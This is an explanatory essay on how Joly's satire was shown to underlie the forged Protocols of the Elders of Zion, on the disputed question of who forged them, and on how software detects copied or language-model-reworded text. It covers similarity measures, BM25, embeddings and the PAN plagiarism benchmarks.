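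But villains who explain secret plans were common in popular fiction, so that resemblance is weak evidence of copying. In a passage that the Biblioteca dell'Archiginnasio quotes, Eco calls Rodin a replica of the "Unknown Superiors", the hidden leaders of older conspiracy stories. Sue and Joly may both have drawn on those stories. The library's page does not set any of Joly's text beside the letter, and Ginzburg, who discusses Joly's models at length, never mentions Sue. The hero of Eco's novel finds it "evident" that Joly had used the letter, but he is a professional forger who has just taken material from it himself. The accusation is plausible, but proving it would require a comparison like Graves's, with shared details as unusual as the mention of Vishnu.

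If Joly borrowed from Sue, the Protocols contain some of Sue's material at second hand. To show that the forger had also read Sue, someone would have to find a passage in the Protocols that matches Sue's letter but has no counterpart in Joly.

There is better evidence for what Joly took from Joseph de Maistre, a French-speaking opponent of the Revolution. In the ninth dialogue Machiavelli says that a constitution must be the work of one man, citing Solon, Lycurgus and Charlemagne among others. Montesquieu replies that Machiavelli is developing a chapter by de Maistre, one of Machiavelli's own disciples. In that chapter, which Ginzburg found, de Maistre says that no assembly can constitute a nation and supports this in a note with a quotation from the real Machiavelli. Joly had praised de Maistre in print a year before the satire and quoted similar passages, including the reference to Machiavelli.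 A reader who compared Joly's Machiavelli directly with the historical one would find a real resemblance but might miss de Maistre as the intermediate source.

Joly also echoes Auguste Romieu, who defended Louis-Napoleon's coming coup in an 1851 pamphlet. Romieu wrote that the word "right" had no meaning for him. Joly's Machiavelli calls the word infinitely vague, and the Protocols call right "an abstract idea established by nothing". Someone who had only Romieu and the Protocols might suspect that the Protocols copied Romieu, and would be partly correct, since the idea probably reached the Protocols through Joly.

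### Who forged the Protocols?

Graves also concluded that the forgery was meant to turn Russian conservatives, especially at court, against the liberals, and that the Okhrana probably supplied the parts that are not from Joly. Comparing the texts in parallel columns cannot establish either conclusion.

He was fairly cautious about how the book had reached Russia. He suggested that Corsicans in Napoleon III's secret police had kept a copy, and that they or their relatives took it with them when they went to work for the Tsar, but he called this "only a theory". The Times was bolder in its leading article. It had "little doubt" that a member of the Russian secret police was responsible, and it mentioned Pyotr Rachkovsky, the former head of that police in Paris, as someone who might have used a confiscated copy.

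There were decent reasons to suspect Rachkovsky. Mr. X.'s copy of Joly had come from an Okhrana officer, and The Times said that investigators had already traced other, clumsier forgeries to Rachkovsky. The timing is weaker evidence. Graves found the date of Nilus's 1905 edition "most significant" because it came out during a revolution that conservatives wanted to blame on Jews. But Krushevan had serialized the Protocols two years earlier, so the revolution may explain why they were useful in 1905, but not why anyone wrote them.

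Mr. X. offered an earlier motive, for which he was Graves's only source. He said the Protocols had surfaced in 1901 and that courtiers had used them against Monsieur Philippe, a French hypnotist with great influence over the Tsar and his wife. Philippe was not Jewish, but his enemies could pass him off as a Zionist agent.

Two witnesses had already given more detail. In February and March 1921 Catherine Radziwill, a Russian princess with convictions for fraud and forgery, said that an agent named Matvei Golovinskii had visited her in Paris in the winter of 1904–5 and shown her the manuscript of the Protocols. She said he had just finished it on Rachkovsky's orders, and she remembered several handwritings, yellowish paper and a big blue ink stain on the first page. In May a French count, Alexandre du Chayla, wrote that Nilus had shown him the French manuscript at a Russian monastery in 1909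 and had admitted getting it from Rachkovsky. His description of the manuscript matched hers in every detail.

Hagemeister notes that du Chayla knew Radziwill's story when he wrote his own, so their agreement about the ink stain adds very little. It would be excellent evidence if the two had never heard of each other. Radziwill's account also has a plain error, because the text that Golovinskii had supposedly just finished had been in print for more than a year.

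Du Chayla was a weak witness in other ways too. In 1913 he had supported the ritual murder charge against Mendel Beilis, a Jew on trial in Kiev, and he testified in Bern only after securing a fee of 4,000 Swiss francs. The Jewish communities that brought the Bern case still built their account on his story. Hagemeister found that Boris Nikolaevsky, a historian who helped coordinate their case, privately thought the story was wrong. In 1937 Nikolaevsky wrote that Rachkovsky "under no circumstances" could have had anything to do with preparing the Protocols. He later explained that saying so at the trial would have harmed the campaign against Hitler. His opinion carries weight because he knew the history of the tsarist police and because it undercut his own side's case, but a letter stating his conclusion is weaker evidence than the research behind it would be.

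Golovinskii was named again in 1999, when the Russian historian Mikhail Lepekhine identified him as the author. The JTA news agency report *Author of anti-Semitic ‘Protocols’ identified* said that Lepekhine had worked in recently opened archives. According to the Reason magazine item *Forging Protocols*, Lepekhine thought that monarchists had wanted to persuade Nicholas II that capitalist modernisation was a Jewish plot. Hagemeister replies that there is no evidence for the identification and that the newspapers did not ask for any. Archives could show that Golovinskii wrote propaganda for the government, but that would only make him a candidate, because many people did the same.

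The main alternative is that the forger worked in Russia. De Michelis (2021), in *Protocolli dei savi di Sion*, bases this view on comparing six Russian editions from 1903 to 1906 and on a typescript later found in a Moscow library. The typescript was among the papers of Illarion Vorontsov-Dashkov, a powerful imperial official whom nobody had connected with the Protocols. Someone had restored by hand words that the typist left out, and some of them match Joly. The Russian historian Lyubov Ulyanova, who announced the find, thought the handwriting very similar to Georgy Butmi's.

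De Michelis, who had not yet examined the typescript, concluded that Butmi was largely responsible for the text and that the police story was definitively disproved. The corrections do not support so strong a conclusion. Whoever restored the missing words must have had a fuller version, but a proofreader working from someone else's manuscript would have made the same corrections as the author. If the handwriting is Butmi's, he was very close to the origin of the text, but this does not show that he composed it. No comparable document is known for Golovinskii.

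Ginzburg raises a different objection, that Joly's book was forgotten and hard to find by 1900. The only known new edition from the preceding thirty years is a Spanish translation from Buenos Aires. He therefore looks for a French connection and follows an old suggestion about Édouard Drumont, a leading French antisemite. In the 1870s Drumont wrote for the same newspaper as Joly. In the 1890s he was in Brussels, where Joly's satire had first appeared, and threatened to revive the old pamphlets against Napoleon III. Ginzburg admits that this does not prove that Drumont reused the satire or passed it to anyone in Russia. He suspects that the forgery took shape around early 1899, but the Protocols seem to allude to the murder of President McKinley in September 1901. If they do, the text was finished after the murder.

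A Russian compiler could have used a French source, since copies of the book could travel, as Mr. X.'s evidently did. Ginzburg reports that, on De Michelis's theory, the forgers might have had only a collection of extracts. The parallels cannot rule this out, because good extracts would preserve the reference to Vishnu, the passage on the loan and the order of the argument.

Evidence from style does not identify a person either. According to the historian Yohanan Petrovsky-Shtern, the scholar Vadim Skuratovskii traced the language of the Protocols to an anti-French and anti-liberal strain in Russian conservative thought. That supports a Russian origin, but many Russian conservatives wrote in that strain.

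In 2008 Hagemeister held that nobody knew who made the Protocols, when, or why. By 2014 he had moved closer to the Russian theory. Hewitt (2014), in *Talk by Dr Michael Hagemeister on the so-called protocols*, records him telling a Cambridge audience that unknown authors had written the text in Russia between April 1902 and August 1903, and that there had probably never been a French original. The Russian theory is currently better supported, because the Paris story depends on two unreliable witnesses, one of whom had read the other's account.

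### Why copying refuted this document

Uncertainty about who the forger was does not make the Protocols more credible. Nilus had presented them as the record of a real meeting. To still believe in that meeting, a reader would have to suppose that one of the Elders had recited Joly's book more or less in order, including some of Montesquieu's lines, and that a secretary had recorded it as Jewish policy. Comparing the texts cannot strictly rule this out. But the document was the only evidence that the meeting had taken place, and someone with a copy of Joly's book could have written the speeches without any meeting.

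The passages that nobody has traced also lost their authority, even if the forger made them up rather than copying them. That authority came entirely from the claim that the whole document was a genuine record.

Most copied texts make no claim of this kind. A local newspaper that reprints an agency's report of a real flood word for word also repeats any mistake in the number of dead. The Times pamphlet of 1921 was right that the Protocols paraphrase Joly but wrong that they first appeared in 1905. If a later writer copied both statements, matching the two texts word for word would not show which statement was true.

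## How software searches for copied and reworded text

Mr. X. recognised one phrase of the Protocols in Joly's book, then read on to find the rest. Software splits this work into two stages. In source retrieval, a program searches the candidate corpus for a few documents that the suspicious text may come from. In alignment, it compares the text with each of those documents and pairs the matching passages.

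Software separates retrieval from alignment because careful comparison is slow. Wu, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Meaning at Scale*, searched a digital library of 18th-century books with over 32 million pages. Checking every page against every other would take about 500 trillion comparisons. Retrieval therefore uses quick, rough measures, and any source it misses never reaches the alignment stage.

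### Shared word sequences

The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two passages share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores word order. To account for order, a program can compare overlapping sequences of two, three or more words (n-grams, or "shingles") instead of single words. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". The two share 60 per cent of their distinct words, 50 per cent of their two-word sequences and 43 per cent of their three-word sequences. Longer sequences rarely match by chance, but changing one word in the middle of a passage alters three three-word sequences.

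Two of Graves's parallels give very different results in this kind of search. In the first Vishnu pair, Joly has "Like the God Vishnu, my press" and the Protocols have "like the Indian god Vishnu". The other is the long pair about the meanness of the peoples, which includes the phrase "audacious despotism". The counts below ignore capitals and punctuation, treat "hundred" and "hundreds" as different words, and skip the places where Graves left text out.

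| Measure | First Vishnu pair | "Audacious despotism" pair |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words shared | 9 of 35 (0.26) | 26 of 82 (0.32) |
| Two-word sequences shared | 2 of 49 (0.04) | 19 of 125 (0.15) |
| Three-word sequences shared | 0 of 50 (0.00) | 11 of 133 (0.08) |
| Longest shared run | 2 words | 6 words |

The two pairs look about equally close when compared by single words. But a search for three-word sequences easily finds the despotism pair and finds no match in the Vishnu pair, because the word "Indian" splits "like the god Vishnu" in two.

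Most of the nine words that the Vishnu sentences share are words like "the", "of" and "will", which appear in almost any English text. Joly's Vishnu sentence shares 7 of 74 distinct words (0.09) with the despotism passage from the Protocols, which is on a different subject, and Joly's despotism passage scores 0.04 against the Vishnu sentence from the Protocols. The true pairs score clearly higher, but in a collection of millions of pages some unrelated sentences would probably reach 0.26 too. All these scores come from the English translations, which may exaggerate the likeness.

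Jaccard similarity also works poorly when one text is much longer than the other. If a forger copies one paragraph word for word from a long book, the paragraph and the book score close to 0, because most of the book is not in the paragraph. Broder therefore defines a second measure, containment, which divides the number of shared sequences by the number of sequences in the paragraph, so the copied paragraph scores 1.

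### Fingerprints for large collections

Storing every word sequence from millions of documents takes a lot of space, so programs keep a small sample from each. If they picked each sample separately at random, the samples from two identical documents would mostly differ, and the documents would appear unrelated.

MinHash, the method that grew out of Broder's work, avoids this by putting all sequences in the same random order. It uses a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. In the simplest version, each document keeps only its lowest number. Consider all the distinct sequences in two documents together. Each is equally likely to have the lowest number of all. If the one that has it occurs in both documents, both have kept it, and otherwise they have kept different numbers. The chance of a match is therefore the number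 of shared sequences divided by the total, which is the Jaccard similarity:

P(lowest number in A = lowest number in B) = J(A, B)

A single comparison gives a yes or a no, so a program needs many to estimate the similarity. Broder keeps a fixed number of the lowest values from each document, and considers 100 reasonable and 200 more than enough. These take up between 300 and 800 bytes per document, however long it is. In a test on more than 30 million web pages, Broder grouped pages with a resemblance of at least 50 per cent. The method is meant for near-copies of whole pages, and at that setting it would not group the despotism passages, which share only 8 per cent of their three-word sequences.

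Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken designed the program in *Winnowing* to find every copied passage above a chosen length. It deletes spaces and punctuation, then hashes every run of *k* characters. It keeps the lowest of the first *w* hashes, moves along by one hash and repeats. In their worked example, *k* is 5, *w* is 4 and a line from a song gives 17 hashes, starting with 77, 74, 42, 17 and 98. The lowest of the first four is 17, so the program keeps it. The next group, 74, 42, 17 and 98, has the same 17 as its lowest, so the program adds nothing. In total, it keeps five of the 17 hashes.

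If two texts share a run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters, both contain the same *w* consecutive hashes. The program's choice depends only on those hashes, so it keeps the same one from each text. In the example, this guarantees a match for any shared run of eight characters.

Schleimer and his co-authors tested the method on 500,000 web pages with *k* at 50 and *w* at 100. It kept about 2 per cent of the hashes and was certain to find shared runs of 149 characters or more, but could not find any shorter than 50. The six words that the despotism passages share come to 33 letters without spaces, so these settings would miss them. Setting *k* to 20 and *w* to 14 would guarantee a match, but the program would keep about 13 per cent of the hashes and report more stock phrases. The longest shared run in the Vishnu pair is nine letters, "godvishnu", and a search for runs that short would return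 too many accidental matches to be useful.

### Alignment that allows for changes

Biologists who compare genes have a similar problem, because related genes differ by scattered substitutions, insertions and deletions. Their solution, local alignment, gives points for each match and takes points away for each mismatch or skipped item. With words as the items, the program fills in a table using this rule:

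H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g }

H(i, j) is the score of the best alignment that ends at word *i* of one text and word *j* of the other. The number *s* is the score for pairing those two words, and *g* is the penalty for skipping a word. The zero lets an alignment start anywhere, so the program can find a copied passage inside a text that is otherwise different. The highest number in the table marks the end of the best match, and the program works backwards from there to find where the match began.

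Suppose each matching word adds 2 points to the score, and each mismatch or skipped word subtracts 1. The six-word run in the despotism pair then scores 12. Just before it, Joly has "patient to the point of martyrdom under" and the Protocols have "patient to the degree of martyrdom in bearing with". Including these words adds five matches, two mismatches and two skipped words, which raises the score to 18. The best alignment of the whole passage runs from "pitiless" to "kings" and scores 27.

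In the Vishnu pair, the program can skip "Indian" and match "like the god Vishnu", for a score of 7. But any two texts that both contain "at the end of the" score 10, because "the" earns as many points as "Vishnu".

Filling in the whole table for every pair of books would take too long. BLAST, a program made for biological sequences, saves time by first looking for short matches and then trying to extend them. Rantala, Nivala and colleagues, in *Applying BLAST to Text Reuse Detection in Finnish Newspapers and Journals, 1771–1910*, used it on scanned newspapers. The software that turns page images into text often misreads letters in old print, which breaks exact matches but only slightly lowers an alignment's score.

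### What a search of three and a half centuries of books found

Rosson, Mäkelä and colleagues (2023), in *Reception Reader*, ran a modified version of BLAST on two collections that cover a considerable part of the books published in Britain between 1450 and 1800. They needed a computing cluster and still had to accept slightly worse detection for the search to finish. It produced 961 million data points.

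Experts checked by hand 1,400 cases where the program found that other works had reused the philosopher David Hume's essays. They confirmed about 1,200, and the rest were repetitions. A comparison with a scholarly edition showed that the program also found every passage Hume had reused from his *Treatise of Human Nature* in a later book, except those in footnotes. This is good evidence that the method finds quotations and light revisions, but it is little help in judging whether the method would catch a forger who changes most of the words.

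The 961 million data points overcount acts of copying, partly because scanning errors can break one long quotation into several matches. Popular passages inflate the total much more, because the program links every book that contains a passage to every other. If 300 books quote the same Bible verse, the program records 44,850 links, although the books may all have taken it directly from the Bible. *Pair-Level Essay-Scale Republication and Reuse from Fragmented Historical Text Reuse* (2026) addresses the broken quotations by joining fragments into essay-length passages, starting from 17 of Hume's books.

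Newspapers reprinted each other constantly. *The Long-Term Reuse of Text in the Finnish Press, 1771–1920* (Salmi, Rantala and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Finnish project searched 5.1 million pages, and *Tekstien uudelleenkäyttö suomalaisessa sanoma- ja aikakauslehdistössä 1771–1920* reports that it found about 13.8 million groups of repeated text. *Text reuse clusters in the Swedish-language press 1645-1918* (Salmi, 2023) reports more than 101 million overlaps in 7.5 million pages, which form almost 22 million groups. The Language Bank of Finland's entry for the same data says the search looked for fragments longer than 300 characters. Joly's sentence about Vishnu has only about 150 characters in English, so this search would have missed it even if someone had copied it exactly.

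### Giving rare words more weight

BM25, a formula that many search engines use, deals with the problem that "Vishnu" tells a searcher more than "the". It scores a document D against a query Q, such as a sentence from the suspicious text, by adding up a value for each word *t* of the query:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f ÷ [ f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L ÷ L_avg) ]

IDF(t) = ln [ 1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5) ]

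Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length and *L*_avg is the average document length. *N* is the number of documents in the collection, and *n* is the number that contain the word. IDF stands for "inverse document frequency" and is high for rare words. The setting *k₁*, often between 1.2 and 2, controls how much a repeated word adds to the score, and *b* controls how much the formula penalises long documents.

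In an invented collection of a million passages, "Vishnu" occurs in 100, "god", "hands" and "opinion" in 50,000 each, and "the" in 950,000. The IDF is 9.2 for "Vishnu", 3.0 for each of the next three words and 0.05 for "the". If the passage from Joly is of average length and *k₁* is 1.2, a word that occurs in it once adds 45 per cent of its IDF to the score. "Vishnu" therefore adds 4.2, slightly more than "god", "hands" and "opinion" together. BM25 would give the Vishnu pair a fairly high score even though the two sentences share no three-word sequence. The despotism pair would also score fairly high, because its sentences share "audacious", "martyrdom" and "pitiless".

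Joly's passage could score high and still not come first. A passage on Hindu mythology might mention Vishnu ten times, along with his hands and the other gods. The formula limits the benefit of repetition, but ten mentions still count about twice as much as one, which would be enough to put that passage ahead of Joly's. If the collection were mostly about Hinduism, "Vishnu" would be a common word and would hardly count.

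A searcher can get around this by searching for many sentences separately and seeing which document keeps coming up. The mythology book might rank first for the sentence on Vishnu, but it would not also match the sentences on journalists, pamphlet taxes and loans. The leading team at PAN, a yearly competition in text analysis, used roughly this method in 2026. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team's program searched for each sentence separately, by BM25 and by meaning, and then combined the rankings.

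BM25 still needs the two texts to have words in common. *Retrieving Patristic References and Modelling Topics in Bullinger's Reformation Correspondence* (2026) notes that word-based retrieval works well on exact or lightly changed text but gets worse with paraphrase and allusion. It also cites a study of St Jerome's letters in which an overlap of two words could turn out to be a deliberate quotation when the researchers checked the grammar and context. The longest run of words shared by the Vishnu sentences is also two words.

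### Comparing meanings, including across languages

An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The model learns this from examples, such as pairs of sentences that say the same thing in different words. Programs usually compare two lists, *a* and *b*, by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

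The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The bottom is found by drawing each list as an arrow and multiplying the arrows' lengths. Two arrows that point in exactly the same direction have a similarity of 1. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96.

An embedding model should place the two Vishnu sentences fairly close together, because both describe a many-handed press that deals with every kind of opinion. It can link "my press" to "these newspapers", which none of the word-based methods can do. The exact score would depend on the model.

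Wu and colleagues tested how well this works on old books. They took 20 passages from John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, searched their 32 million pages with an off-the-shelf embedding model and removed the matches that BLAST had already found. Five experts judged a sample of the rest. Among the top five results for each passage, 18 per cent were paraphrases of Locke, 44 per cent engaged with the same idea without clearly rewording him, 24 per cent were only on the same topic and 14 per cent did not match.

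For two passages that had worked especially well, the experts judged the top 200 results. They counted 313 works that paraphrased Locke or engaged with his idea, and 22 that repeated his words. A search for exact wording can therefore miss a great deal of influence. But the 313 works may not all have copied Locke, because most of the results that the experts accepted in the wider sample were shared ideas rather than paraphrases, and a writer can get a shared idea from many sources. Only one expert judged each result, typically in about 19 seconds.

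The model also depended on wording more than one might expect. Good matches near the top of the rankings shared more words with Locke than good matches near the bottom. A forger who thoroughly changes the vocabulary could therefore push the source down the list, even in a search by meaning.

Joly's French and the Russian of the first printed Protocols use different alphabets, so word sequences, fingerprints and BM25 would find almost nothing in common except perhaps some numerals and the Latin quotation about kings. To use these methods, a searcher could first translate one text into the other's language, or both into English. A program that translated Joly without seeing the Protocols would avoid the bias that may have affected the translation in The Times.

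The alternative is an embedding model trained on several languages, which gives a sentence and its translation similar lists of numbers. Wu and colleagues used a model that supports over 50 languages. French makes up 3.3 per cent of their collection but 9.5 per cent of the results that engaged with Locke's ideas, so the model could match English to French. All the paraphrases in the sample were in English, but there were only about 20. Latin, which the model does not support, appeared only among the results that did not match.

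### Why texts on the same topic produce false matches

Both BM25 and embedding models can match texts that were written independently. Two reports of the same earthquake mention the same town, death toll and minister. BM25 scores them as similar because they share rare names, and an embedding model gives them similar lists of numbers because they mean nearly the same thing, but the reporters may never have seen each other's work. The same happens with propaganda, because independent writers who attack the same politician in the same week will often use the same names and accusations.

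*Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) shows roughly how common such matches are. The study compared 1,037 English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with 237,551 articles the agency had received from foreign agencies in seven languages. A program compared sentences from the same day, counted a cosine similarity above 0.6 as a match, and found 8,432 matching pairs. In more than half of these, the Slovenian agency had created its article before the foreign one arrived, so it could not have copied the foreign article. Removing those pairs left 4,004.

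Publication times cannot show which of the remaining 4,004 matches are real copies. When two agencies cover the same event independently, one usually publishes first, so about half of these accidental matches will appear in the order that copying would require. Kuntur and colleagues also tried their method on a set of paraphrases and near-misses from other sources. Both averaged a similarity above 0.7, so the cut-off of 0.6 could not separate them.

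A higher cut-off would remove some false matches but also some true ones. Wu and colleagues found no single score that separated the passages related to Locke from the others, and the best cut-off changed from one passage to the next.

Alignment can go wrong in the same way after retrieval has found the right document. In the 2025 competition, the organisers replaced paragraphs in scientific papers with reworded paragraphs from other papers on similar subjects. They also had a language model reword some of the papers' own paragraphs, which were not copied from the other paper. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, report that two of the embedding models they tried flagged these paragraphs more often than the copied ones, one of them about twice as often. They suspect that the papers in each pair were so similar in subject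 that almost any paragraph seemed to match.

The best protection against false matches is the kind of evidence Graves had. A program can check whether the matching passages appear in the same order in both documents and share details that are rare in other texts on the subject. A cosine score for a single pair of sentences doesn't measure either of these things.

### Sources that are not in the collection

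A program cannot find a source outside the texts it searches, any more than Wolf could. The library that Wu and colleagues searched covers the 18th century, so it does not contain Joly's satire of 1864. Searching it for the sources of the Protocols would still return a ranked list, because some page always has the highest score. The top result might well be a work by the real Machiavelli or Montesquieu, which a careless searcher could mistake for the source.

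A search can also find an intermediate copy and miss the original. Kuntur and colleagues assumed that the earliest matching article was the most likely source. This assumption is sensible if the collection is nearly complete, but if the original is missing from it, the earliest match may be a copy.

*The reuse of texts in Finnish newspapers and journals, 1771–1920* notes that digital collections often contain only part of what was printed. The Finnish collection is an exception and has practically every issue from the period. Digital libraries generally hold more out-of-copyright books than recent ones, and more books in widely read languages than in small ones. Some charge for access. Rosson and colleagues' search tool is free, but reading the complete text of an 18th-century book requires a library with a licence.

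Collections of internet material have different gaps. Web archives save copies of pages when their software visits, so they can miss a page that someone posts and deletes between visits. They usually cannot save pages that require a login. Many newspapers put articles behind a paywall, so an archive may have only the headline and the first few lines. Researchers can collect posts from public channels on messaging services such as Telegram, but for a private group they generally need a member to share the messages. If a propagandist takes a text from a private group, rewords it and publishes it on a website, an outsider may not find the original even after searching all the publicly available material.

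## Test results on text rewritten by language models

When a search program finds no source for a suspicious article, an investigator can't tell whether the program missed the source or the collection never contained it. In a controlled test, researchers choose the sources, have a language model reword them, and count how many the program finds.

Early studies of machine paraphrase mostly tested whether people or software could tell that a machine had reworded a passage. Even a correct judgement does not identify the source text. Wahle's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, brings several of these studies together. On Wikipedia passages, people judged correctly 78.4 per cent of the time and trained language models 89.6 per cent. On scientific papers, people were correct 55.7 per cent of the time, not much better than chance,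 and the models 66.5 per cent.

*PlagBench* (2024) contains 46,500 pairs, each made up of a source text and a model's word-for-word copy, paraphrase or summary of it. When language models sorted the pairs, they did worst on the summaries, probably because a summary leaves out much of what a reader could compare with the source.

### Reworded paragraphs in scientific papers

PAN's organisers ran a plagiarism task until 2015 and revived it in 2025 for text reworded by language models. For the new test, Greiner-Petter and colleagues made 78,038 pairs of similar scientific papers. In 54,173 of them, one paper contained paragraphs from the other, reworded by one of three models. The rest contained no reuse. Every program received both papers, so the test covered alignment but not retrieval.

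The organisers used three kinds of instruction. The simplest, used for 60 per cent of the paragraphs, was "Paraphrase the given paragraph for a professional audience". Another was to change the sentence structure and share as few words with the original as possible. For the last 10 per cent, the model had to rephrase the paragraph completely and make it follow on from the one before it.

A program from 2012 that looks for shared word sequences found only 8 per cent of the reused text. The best embedding model, Linq, found 82 per cent at a precision of 58 per cent. For every 100 pages of reused text, it would find 82 and also flag about 59 pages that did not come from the source. The organisers added Linq as a further baseline after the competition, and none of the four teams matched it overall. The best team found half of the reused text at a precision of 48 per cent.

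Almost all the programs found more reused text where the model had followed the simple instruction, and all did worst on paragraphs that a model had completely rephrased to fit their new surroundings. They found text by Mistral, the smallest of the three models, more easily than text by the other two. The organisers think Mistral paraphrased less well.

The same programs did badly on PAN's plagiarism data from 2012. One team's recall fell from 57 per cent to 3 per cent, another's fell from 38 per cent to 1 per cent, and Linq's fell to 45 per cent. The old word-sequence program found 35 per cent of the reused text, and 99 per cent of what it flagged was in fact reused. Part of the drop occurred because the embedding baselines compared whole paragraphs, which matched the reused passages in the 2025 data but suits the older data poorly. The programs' cut-offs had also been set on the 2025 data.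 An investigator has the same problem, because nobody knows in advance how long the copied passages in a piece of propaganda will be or how heavily someone has reworded them.

The organisers thought their test unrealistic because real plagiarists seldom start from someone's finished paper and swap paragraphs into it. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026), their plan for the following year, adds that simple embedding comparisons had found the swapped paragraphs fairly easily.

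### Finding the sources among 100,000 papers

For 2026, PAN's organisers had models write complete papers from several sources and asked the teams to find those sources among 100,000 scientific articles. Greiner-Petter and colleagues gave a model two related papers. The model merged their abstracts, shortened the result so that it no longer sounded like a combination of several works, and wrote a new paper from it. To add another source, they gave the model the new paper and the next original.

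Four models produced 898 usable papers in this way, and the organisers kept 200 for the test. They first removed some papers by length. Two other models then scored the rest, partly on how many searchable clues to its sources each paper had kept. The scoring penalised papers whose sources were too obvious or almost impossible to recover. Another model then chose 50 papers from each of the four original models. Most of the 200 had three sources, and the others had two or four.

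BM25, which gives rare words more weight, put 58 per cent of the sources in its top ten results. The Linq embeddings, the previous year's best method, put 45 per cent there. The winning team combined BM25 with another embedding model and put 85 per cent in the top ten and 96 per cent in the top hundred.

Word matching, which had found almost nothing in 2025, now beat embeddings. One reason is that the 2012 program needs word sequences, which rewording breaks up, while BM25 counts single words, many of which remain. A model that rewrites a physics paper can hardly avoid naming the particles or methods the paper describes. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think BM25's success comes mostly from these technical terms and from the length of the papers, which contain many such terms that may survive.

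The task was also harder for the embeddings than in 2025. They compared whole papers, and a paper that mixes three sources may not be especially close in meaning to any of them. The organisers had picked the sources from groups of papers on related subjects, so there were probably many similar papers that the model had never been given.

Later experiments on the same 200 papers suggest that the amount of text searched for at once mattered more than whether the search matched words or meaning. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared searches for one sentence at a time with searches for the whole paper.

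| Method | Searches for | Sources in the top ten | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | The whole paper | 58% | Greiner-Petter and colleagues |
| Linq embeddings | The whole paper | 45% | Greiner-Petter and colleagues |
| BM25 | Single sentences | 60% | Guo and colleagues |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | The whole paper | 52% | Guo and colleagues |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | Single sentences | 73% | Guo and colleagues |
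| Linq embeddings | Single sentences | 84% | Guo and colleagues |
| BM25 and GTE embeddings combined | Single sentences | 85% | Greiner-Petter and colleagues |

With single sentences, embeddings are ahead again, and Linq alone comes close to the winning team. The two groups' set-ups differ slightly, since BM25 on whole papers scored 52 per cent for Guo and colleagues and 58 for the organisers. That difference is much too small to explain Linq's rise from 45 to 84. The winning team also found that single sentences worked better than any longer passage it tried.

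Sources that the model used early were harder to find. When a paper had three sources, programs often found the one the model was given last and missed the two it had merged at the start. The winning team's program did not show this pattern, so the early sources had left some trace. Propaganda can also be rewritten several times, and the earliest source, which a historian would most want to find, may then be the hardest to recover.

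The organisers also tried matching only the numbers in the papers, because models tend to treat numbers as facts and leave them unchanged. This ranked only 17 per cent of the sources in the top ten, because a number on its own occurs in too many papers.

### Papers whose sources left no trace

Someone trying to hide a source would not pick out the papers that kept clues to it, so the organisers made another set with fewer controls. They gave one model, GPT-OSS, three papers at once and had it write a new one from them in a single pass. They removed faulty outputs but did not otherwise select among the results, which left 543 papers. The first published version of this part of the study included invalid test papers, so the figures here come from the organisers' corrected version.

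BM25 now put 55 per cent of the sources in its top ten and the Linq embeddings 53 per cent, so BM25's lead had almost gone. The winning team had not submitted its code, so nobody could run its program on these papers. Several of the other programs found more sources than they had in the controlled test. One team's program, which split each paper into paragraphs and searched for them with BM25, found 78 per cent, up from 63.

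But the same program was worse at putting a true source first. The organisers' score for this is 1 if the first true source is ranked first, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on. The program's average fell from 0.94 to 0.77. The gap between easy and hard papers seems to have widened. The averages would be about the same if the program ranked all three sources at the top for about three-quarters of the papers and found none for the rest, though other patterns could also produce them.

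Even the controlled set contained a paper for which every program scored zero. The model had received one paper on turning stories into video with AI and another on image recognition, but wrote about digital health tools and mental well-being. The organisers read the result, found no obvious connection to either source, and concluded that the model had made it all up.

In such a case, a log of the prompt would show the two sources the operator supplied, but the model took no wording, structure or content from them. A better search program would not help, because there is no reused text to find. The organisers did not use the less controlled set for their official ranking because they could not say how many of its papers still contained enough of their sources to count as plagiarism.

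If a propagandist gives a model an article and the model mostly ignores it, the investigator's search will find nothing, just as if the article had never existed. The percentages above count a source as missed whether or not the model used it, so they should be read with some care.

### Measuring how much a source helps to predict a text

Guo and colleagues propose a way to compare a suspicious text with a possible source that does not depend directly on shared words or similar meanings. A language model reads the suspicious text, P, and calculates how probable each word or word fragment was, given the ones before it. It then does the same with the possible source, S, placed in front. If S makes P much easier to predict, P may have taken something from it. They call the improvement the source-conditioned description-length gain:

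D(P ← S) = log p(P | S) − log p(P)

The name comes from data compression. A program that can predict a text well needs fewer bits to store it, so the gain measures how much shorter the stored version of P becomes when the reader already has S. It adds up over the words:

gain for one word = log p(word | S and the words before) − log p(word | the words before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Vishnu" a probability of 0.05 as the next word after "Like the god". When Joly's page is added to the input, the probability rises to 0.8. The gain is the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 2.77. If "the" rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the gain is only 0.05, because the word was already likely. A word that the source makes less likely has a negative gain. The method therefore gives most weight to unlikely words that the source makes much more likely, which is roughly how Graves weighed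 Vishnu against Sulla.

The formula also looks like the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, but the gain compares having the source at hand with not having it, while the likelihood ratio compares copying with independent writing. Two independent reports of the same earthquake can therefore also produce a high gain.

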